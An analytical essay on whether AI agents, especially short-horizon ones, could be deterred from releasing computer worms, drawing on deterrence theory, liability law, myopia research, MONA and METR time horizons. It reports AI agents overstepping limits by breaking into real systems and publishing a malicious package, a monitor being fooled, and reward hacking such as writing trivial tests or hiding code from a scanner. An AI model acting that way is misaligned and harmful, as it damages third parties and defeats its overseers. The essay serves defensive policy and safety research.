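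WannaCry and NotPetya did enough harm for governments to have their intelligence agencies find out who released them. Slammer also did serious harm, cutting off most broadband customers in South Korea, but its author is still unknown. One likely difference is that investigators could compare the 2017 worms with earlier attacks by the same groups, which they can't do when someone releases a single worm and then stops.

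Early accusations can also be wrong. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) describes a theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase that many people blamed on Russia. In 2015, US prosecutors traced it to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Governments may know more than they publish. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, US officials at first withheld much of their evidence, and many specialists doubted that North Korea was responsible.

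### Weighing a penalty against a gain

Nye defines deterrence as dissuading someone by making them believe that an action will cost them more than they expect to gain. For punishment, this can be written as a simple inequality. Let *g* be the gain from a release, *p* the chance of punishment and *s* its severity, measured in the same units as the gain. Let *w* be the weight that the actor gives now to events at the time of the punishment, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as to the present). The threat deters if

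*p* × *w* × *s* > *g*

| Chance of punishment (*p*) | Weight on that time (*w*) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | More than the gain |
| 20% | 1 | More than 5 times the gain |
| 20% | 0.5 | More than 10 times the gain |
| 100% | 0 | No penalty is large enough |

If investigators cannot identify the actor, or the authorities cannot reach it, *p* is close to zero. If the actor will no longer exist when the penalty arrives, or does not care now about what happens then, *w* is zero. Nye stresses that deterrence depends on perception, so the actor's own estimate of these quantities determines whether it is deterred. An attacker who can deny involvement still cannot be sure how much the other side knows.

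Investigators identified suspects in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, but American police cannot make arrests in Pyongyang or Moscow. Charges can still be useful without arrests. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese officers for stealing trade secrets, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. That September, China's president agreed that neither government would support such theft. Nye is unsure how much China's behaviour changed, but its stated policy did change, apparently without anyone going to prison.

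China had a great deal of trade to lose. Nye calls this kind of restraint "entanglement," and in an article published a few months before WannaCry he doubted that it would have much effect on North Korea, which has few economic ties to the rest of the world. Shared norms did not prevent the attacks of 2017 either. In 2015 a United Nations group that included Russia had agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but two years later NotPetya stopped ports on several continents.

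Nye points out that deterrence can be useful without being perfect. Nobody knows how many people have decided against releasing a worm because they feared prison, and a list of released worms cannot show those decisions.

### An agent that ends before the penalty

Suppose an AI agent's goals concern only its current episode, a two-hour task, and releasing a worm would help it finish. Any trial, fine or retraining would come after the episode. For this agent *w* is zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero however large *p* and *s* are. Even a perfect record of its actions, which would raise *p* to 100 percent, would not change its choice.

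This is a separate problem from anonymity, which protected Slammer's author. Better forensics or a reward for informants might have identified that person and made the next author worry about being caught, but they cannot make an agent care about punishment that comes at a time its goals do not cover.

Nye considers terrorists who seek martyrdom always difficult to deter. They are the closest human case in his article to a strictly myopic agent, but even they usually care what happens to their families or their cause after they die. Such an agent would not care about anything that happens later, so threats of later punishment would not deter it.

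*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions against AI agents that break the law, including disabling them, banning them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, and altering or destroying them. Some of these could stop a model from offending again, which would be valuable against one that commits the same fraud every day. They are less useful against a worm, because a single release can cause worldwide damage and the copies would keep spreading after the authorities deleted the model.

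Nye describes four ways to dissuade an attacker, and they differ in how well they would work on such an agent:

| Means | Need to identify the attacker | Effect on an agent with no goals beyond its episode |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Yes | None, unless it comes during the episode |
| Denial (making the attack fail) | No | Works if the agent expects to fail during the episode |
| Entanglement | No | None, unless the attack harms the agent's own task |
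| Norms | To some degree | None through reputation; some if training has instilled them |

Denial is the most promising form of deterrence, because even an agent that cares only about the next two hours has no reason to attempt something it expects to fail in that time. But the defence has to block whatever the agent wants from the release. If the agent needs only one more machine to finish its task, a filter that contains the worm the next morning will not deter it.

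### Moving the penalty into the decision

Some legal scholars propose building the penalty into the agent. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes Lemley and Casey, who wrote that robots will be deterred only if their algorithms "include sanctions as part of the risk-reward calculus". In *Hard AI Crime* (2024), Nerantzi and Sartor make a similar proposal for cases where an agent does something criminal despite its designer's best efforts, so nobody can fairly be blamed. They argue that such an agent can still be deterred if it counts criminal sanctions against an action when deciding whether to take it.

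An agent built this way would subtract the expected penalty from an action's value before deciding whether to take it. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points and breaking into a real company's systems to do it carries a penalty of 100. If the agent estimates a 20 percent chance that the company is real, the expected penalty is 20 points and it holds back, but at 5 percent the expected penalty is only 5 points and it goes ahead.

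A built-in penalty could work on a myopic agent, because it applies at the moment of decision. But it depends on the agent's own estimate, and an agent with a task to finish may judge the evidence badly. Before it published a malicious package on the real Internet, Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It might have reached the same conclusion even with a built-in penalty.

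In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their users order those actions or would benefit from them. They do not demand perfect obedience to every law, and they think the case for such agents is strongest where the stakes are high, as in government. They suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent there might first have to show that it follows the law.

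The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the person they serve. If a henchman cares whether its user goes to prison next year, a threat against the user also influences the henchman, even if it will be gone by then. A strictly myopic agent would not care what happens next year, either to itself or to its user.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that modern AI systems are not code in the usual sense, and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. The objection is weaker than it looks, because O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to train a general disposition to obey the law, not to write laws into an agent one by one. It does show why training might fail to produce that disposition reliably.

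Both proposals change the agent before it acts, so a developer has to carry them out. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the training or undo it.

### Liability for developers and operators

The prospect of punishment can influence the companies and people who build and run agents, because they usually outlast any episode and care about next year's losses. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing an AI system is not justified, and that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would be better. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law also treats humans as the only proper targets of punishment. It would hold them responsible if they failed to build in a mechanism for obeying the law or delegated carelessly.

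Criminal law may not cover every case. Under the rule in the Morris appeal, a defendant must have intended to enter computers without authorization. Anthropic meant its agents to attack practice targets, so such a rule would be hard to apply to anyone at the company when the agents entered real targets. Civil liability for carelessness would suit this situation better, because a victim would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

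Civil liability gives people too little reason to prevent harm they could not fully pay for, because they can lose only what they own. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a company worth $100 million runs agents with a 1 percent chance per year of releasing a worm that does $10 billion in damage, about as much as NotPetya. A safeguard would halve that chance, preventing an average of $50 million in damage a year. But the company can't pay more than $100 million, so the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $500,000 a year, and the company has no financial reason to spend more than that. If investigators traced only one release in five, the reduction would be $100,000 a year.

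A company worth well over $10 billion would have much better incentives, because it could lose the full amount. A negligence rule would slightly improve the smaller company's incentives. If installing the safeguard counted as reasonable care and freed the company from liability, it would save the company its whole expected liability of $1 million a year.

Compulsory insurance could help more. If the smaller company had to carry $1 billion of cover, the safeguard would save its insurer an average of $5 million a year in claims. Before any agent ran, the insurer could require the safeguard or charge less for a policy with it, but it would need a way to check that the safeguard worked. Insurers might also refuse to sell such cover, since a fault in one popular model could lead to claims under many policies at once.

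In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that safety rules set in advance have an advantage over lawsuits when those who cause harm cannot pay for it or are likely to escape being sued. Both could easily be true of someone who releases a worm. This supports requiring checks before deployment, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for high-stakes uses, instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

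### Hosted models and stolen hardware

Liability also depends on evidence that links a release to someone. A company that hosts a model can keep records of what its agents did and which customer gave the instructions. Anthropic used such records to reconstruct its agents' break-ins, although it took about seven months to find one of them. That delay hardly weakens the threat of liability for a company that expects to be in business for years. The records are less useful against an outside attacker who works through a stolen account.

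An open-weight model on stolen hardware may leave no such records. Everyone who downloads the same model gets the same file, so a copy on an infected machine would not reveal who had started it. The model's publisher would be easy to find, but a court might not hold the publisher responsible for what a stranger did with the model.

Investigators might still get a tip, as they did about Sasser, but that becomes less likely if an AI agent replaces human accomplices who could inform on the culprit. *Law-Following AI* points out that AI henchmen would have no selfish reason to betray their users for a lighter sentence, and that users might be able to erase the agents' memories.

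The threat of liability can therefore deter some worm releases by making identifiable developers or operators more careful, provided they have enough to lose. But no later penalty can deter a strictly myopic agent, even if it is certain to be identified. If someone runs that agent anonymously on stolen hardware, the threat of liability has little effect on that person either, so protection depends mainly on making the attack fail.

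## Whether a short-horizon AI system could still release a worm

A strictly myopic agent does not care about punishment after its episode ends, which makes it hard to deter. Some researchers see the same indifference as a safety feature, because it removes the reason to gather power or deceive people for later gain.

Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, illustrate this with a simple game. Pressing a button earns the agent 1 point in the current episode but costs it 10 points in the next. Refraining stands for deception, because a deceptive agent also gives something up now to gain more later. If the agent multiplies the next episode's points by a weight *γ*, pressing is worth

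1 − 10*γ*

The agent refrains from pressing if *γ* is above 0.1, so even slight concern for the next episode is enough to produce the behaviour that represents deception. A myopic agent, with a *γ* of zero, always presses.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops the idea into a design with a proof. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who rewards its answers. It tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves. By the time the agent could affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it tries to maximise, so gaining power there would not help it.

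The agent also has to believe this. It might instead believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the number. Cohen and colleagues discourage such beliefs by penalising models of the world that use a lot of memory during an episode, since keeping track of events outside the room should take more memory. They prove that a severe enough penalty will probably make the agent unambitious in the long run, if that assumption about memory is right and nobody tampers with the computer. The design would need far more computing power than anyone has.

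The safety of this design depends as much on the room as on the short horizon. If the same agent had an Internet connection, it could change the outside world in ways that affected its own reward before the episode ended.

Even an agent confined to the room has no incentive to consider what its answers do after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues accept that it may learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones, but they do not consider this dangerous because the operators can discover the fault and try again. That is reasonable for a mistaken theory about cancer, but not for a program that starts spreading the first time someone runs it.

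### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a short horizon to the training of language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if high rewards follow it at any later point in the episode. A model can therefore learn a plan whose early steps only pay off later, even if no human understands the plan. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) judges each action on its own:

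reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. It then wrote the program and earned reward for each test the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests that all had the same answer, and then a trivial program that passed them. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

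With MONA, the first step was not rewarded for success in the second, so training gave the model no incentive to make the tests easy. With the same feedback, the model received a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the same experiment, the model could have written a program that listed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. They warn that this could be a severe constraint for very capable systems. Starting a finished worm can take one command, which nobody can divide into smaller steps.

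### Low and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. In such a situation, developers can collect the system's errors and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

In his formal version, *ρ* is the most damage one decision can do, and *k* is roughly how many decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. Their product, *ρk*, is the most damage the system can do in that time, and the stakes are low only if *ρk* is small compared with everything at risk. If the worst mistake costs $100 and the system makes 1,000 decisions in that time, *ρk* is $100,000. A single release that did $10 billion in damage, as NotPetya may have, would cost 100,000 times as much.

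A fast or destructive worm is therefore a high-stakes case. Retraining the agent would improve its next decision but would not stop the copies already running on other people's machines. A slow worm that destroys nothing is closer to a low-stakes case, because defenders have time to remove it and owners lose no data.

Christiano divides the problem of making AI systems safe into "low stakes" and "handling catastrophes", and starts with low stakes because it is easier to define. He does not claim that methods for low stakes would cover cases like the release of a worm. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster if people do not understand what the system is doing.

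Shortening an agent's horizon changes what it cares about but does not reduce *ρ*, which depends on what one action can cause in the rest of the world.

### Three routes to a release

A myopic agent could release a worm because a user told it to. If its only goal is to carry out the current instruction, a short horizon gives it no reason to refuse. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions, however harmful, serves some myopic goal. Knowing that an agent is myopic therefore never guarantees it is safe. The user can also supply the long-term purpose that the agent lacks, as when a criminal who plans to collect ransoms for a year needs the agent's help for only a few minutes.

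A short-horizon AI system could also release a worm by mistake. Xu and Hubinger say that myopia does not make an agent more competent. In their example, an agent that imitates people sees someone buying paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire them, and turns the universe into paperclips. More realistically, an agent studying a captured worm might run it on a machine that it wrongly believes is isolated. Robert Morris's design error shows that a worm can do great harm without destructive intent. A myopic agent might even check its work less carefully, because harm that appears after the episode does not count against its goal.

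Finally, an AI system could release a worm to complete its current task. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 were apparently trying to finish their tests, and none needed a worm for that. A worm would be more useful for a task that rewards reaching many machines, or one that needs more computing power than the agent has.

The worm would have to help the agent before the episode ended, so its speed matters. By the equation used earlier, a worm like Slammer infects over 7,000 machines in little more than two minutes, which is fast enough for almost any task. The Toronto laboratory worm took about five days to reach half of 33 machines, so it would be useless to an agent with a two-hour episode. The fastest worms are the most useful to a short-horizon agent and the hardest for defenders to stop. The agent would also have no reason to include a kill switch unless the task required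 one.

The first route has the best evidence, since language models have already spread copies of themselves when researchers told them to. The 2026 incidents show that a mistaken belief and an unfinished task can lead an agent to publish malicious code, but no agent is known to have released a worm that way.

### How long the historical worms took to prepare

Releasing a worm is quick and may fit within a short horizon, but preparing one can take weeks. One objection is that a myopic agent would not work for weeks towards something that benefits it only after its episode ends.

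The dates of the five worms allow a rough test. The last column converts each interval into working time for one person at 40 hours a week, except for Witty, where it counts every hour.

| Worm | What the author could build on | What the dates show | Working time in that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Unclear | Testing began at least two weeks before release | 80 hours |
| SQL Slammer | A published exploit | Release about six months after the patch | About 1,000 hours |
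| Witty | Possibly a worm built in advance | Release about 36 hours after the flaw's announcement | 36 hours |
| WannaCry | Existing ransomware and a stolen exploit | Release about four weeks after the leak | 160 hours |
| NotPetya | Existing ransomware, the same exploit and the group's earlier attacks | Release about ten weeks after the leak | About 400 hours |

These figures measure the time available, not the work done. Slammer's author probably used only a small part of those six months, since the worm was tiny and largely copied, but Morris must have written part of his worm before he began testing it. A group like the one behind NotPetya could have worked many times the hours shown. None of the figures includes the work that went into code that already existed.

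### How long a task AI systems can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. This measures the model's ability, not how far ahead an agent's goals reach.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes, and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published an update in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months.

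A working week is slightly longer than the 36 hours Witty's author had after the announcement. Starting from one working week, it takes one doubling to reach the two weeks shown for Morris, two to reach WannaCry's four weeks, and between three and four to reach NotPetya's ten weeks. At the reported rate, reaching ten weeks would take about a year.

METR's own caveats make this comparison less direct:

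- METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task.
- The November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".
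- Models do worse when a task requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

The weakness in judgement would matter more for some worms than for others. Models improve fastest on tasks whose results a program can check automatically, such as writing a working exploit. NotPetya's attackers also had to break into a software supplier and stay unnoticed, which is much harder to practise and score.

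The estimates are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however he analysed the data, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour estimate could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems, so progress through that range was easier than the times suggest. For longer tasks, difficulty rose with length much as METR had assumed.

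Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real work. OpenAI's own figures support him. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. By this measure, agents succeed at least half the time only on tasks that would take a person a few hours at most, far less than a working week. But staff may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, and success varied from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for some kinds of code.

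A 50 percent success rate is also the wrong standard for a dangerous task. An agent with a 35 percent chance of success per attempt would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Failed attempts can alert defenders, but usually not if the agent makes them on its own machine.

### When preparation protects

The objection holds for an agent that has to build a worm from scratch in an episode too short to finish it. It holds even more strongly for an agent trained with MONA, which would learn to prepare a worm only if the overseer approved of the individual steps.

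A short-horizon AI system could still release a worm if someone else had already done the preparation. The Shai-Hulud worm's source code has been public since May 2026, and a user could also give the agent a finished program. The agent would then only have to release the worm.

It may also fail if the episode is long enough. METR counts the time a person would need for a task, and a model can be much faster. Claude Code helped build the Drupal exploit in 51 minutes, while an expert working alone would probably have needed days. A model may therefore do several days of human work in an episode of a few hours. Some agents already run for longer than that, including one that ran for over 24 hours in an Anthropic test.

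Work can also carry over from one episode to the next. In AISI's July test, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. This can happen without any agent having a long-term plan, as long as each one leaves something the next can use.

No AI system has yet been publicly shown to build and release a worm entirely on its own. Even the Toronto worm relied on tools that the researchers had written for it. The long preparation a worm requires therefore offers some protection today, mainly against an agent that starts without existing code. This protection will weaken as models improve and as people publish more finished worms.

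### Motives that a short horizon removes

A second objection is that a short horizon makes a release less likely even if it cannot rule one out. An agent with long-term goals might spread copies of itself to survive being shut down or to collect computing power for later, reasons a strictly myopic agent would not have.

A short horizon could remove long-term motives for releasing a worm, which could matter a great deal for future systems that have such motives. How much this lowers the overall risk depends on how much of the risk comes from those motives. If one episode in ten million leads to a release and people run ten million episodes, the chance of at least one release is about 63 percent. A short horizon that removes all long-term motives would lower that chance to 39 percent if they account for half the risk, but only to 59 percent if they account for a tenth. In the 2026 incidents,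 the task was enough to explain what the agents did, so a shorter horizon would probably have prevented little.

The reduction also requires the agent to actually be myopic. Xu and Hubinger warn that myopic training may not produce myopic thinking. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA only removes an incentive, and that a model could still pursue long-term plans for other reasons.

An agent that cares only about its own episode may still act as if it were far-sighted. In the button game, pressing earns an agent 1 point but takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. Suppose the agents in successive episodes reason alike and know it. Each can conclude that if it presses, the agent before it pressed too. Pressing then leaves it with −9 points and refraining with 0, so it refrains. Uncertainty can have the same effect. If pressing takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth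 step, an agent that does not know which step it is on will refrain once it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past that step.

These cases depend on an unusual kind of reasoning. One reader of Xu and Hubinger's post replied that current training methods should teach reward-seeking agents not to cooperate in this way, but was still concerned about the uncertainty. Later in 2021, Hubinger wrote in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* that he strongly doubted that finding a proper notion of myopia was a fundamental obstacle.

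A short horizon also removes a reason for restraint, the fear of later retraining or deletion.

### Approving each step

The last objection is that an overseer who approves each step would catch the release. Approval could mean approval during training, as in MONA, or a check before each action while the agent is working.

Approval during training can prevent an agent from learning to hide an attack. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is learning to make money and discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a scanner for malicious code catches the ransomware. With ordinary training against the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA it would not learn this, because compressed code would look no more useful to the overseer. But nobody has to approve the agent's actions after training, so this protection depends on the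 agent behaving in new situations as it did in training.

The overseer also has to approve actions by predicting their effects, before seeing them. In another of the paper's experiments, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding on it. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the cheating that MONA had prevented came back. An overseer who waits to see the result loses the benefit of the method, and would also be too late to stop a worm.

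Checking each action before it happens works if the overseer understands the action and can refuse it in time, but neither is guaranteed. Uploading a malicious package looks much like uploading an ordinary one, and NotPetya's first victims installed it as a routine update. The overseer may also make the same mistake as the agent, as when an Anthropic monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

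Reviewing every action is also slow. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the run in which it published its package. At 30 seconds each, a person would have needed about 16 hours to review them, and would probably have been approving them without much thought by the end. Reviewing only the few actions that could affect outsiders would leave time to examine each one properly.

### Limiting the reach of one action

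A short horizon does not limit what a single action can do, so developers and operators have to limit that separately. The two most important permissions to restrict are access to outside networks and the right to publish code that other people's machines will run. Restricting them helps whether the agent would release a worm on instruction, by mistake or as part of a task, and it does not require knowing the agent's goals.

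BoMAI's sealed room is an extreme limit on an agent's contact with the outside world, and few useful agents could work in one. Operators could instead let an agent connect only to the services its task requires, or have a person examine anything it produces before it is published. Narrow credentials also help. In the AntV wave, a credential limited to one package would have kept the attackers from starting with hundreds.

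A worm keeps spreading from the machines it infects, so an agent that can reach only ten machines could still start a worldwide outbreak if any of the ten is vulnerable and has an open connection to the Internet. A limit on which machines the agent can reach therefore also has to cover what those machines can reach.

The limit also has to work without the agent's cooperation, because an agent that can change its own network settings or issue itself new credentials can get around it. Anthropic told its models that they had no Internet access when they did, an error that testing the connection beforehand would have revealed.

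Such limits protect the public only from agents whose operators apply them. Someone who wants to release a worm can run an open-weight model without them. How far the worm spreads then depends on how many machines are patched and whether package registries check packages before distributing them.
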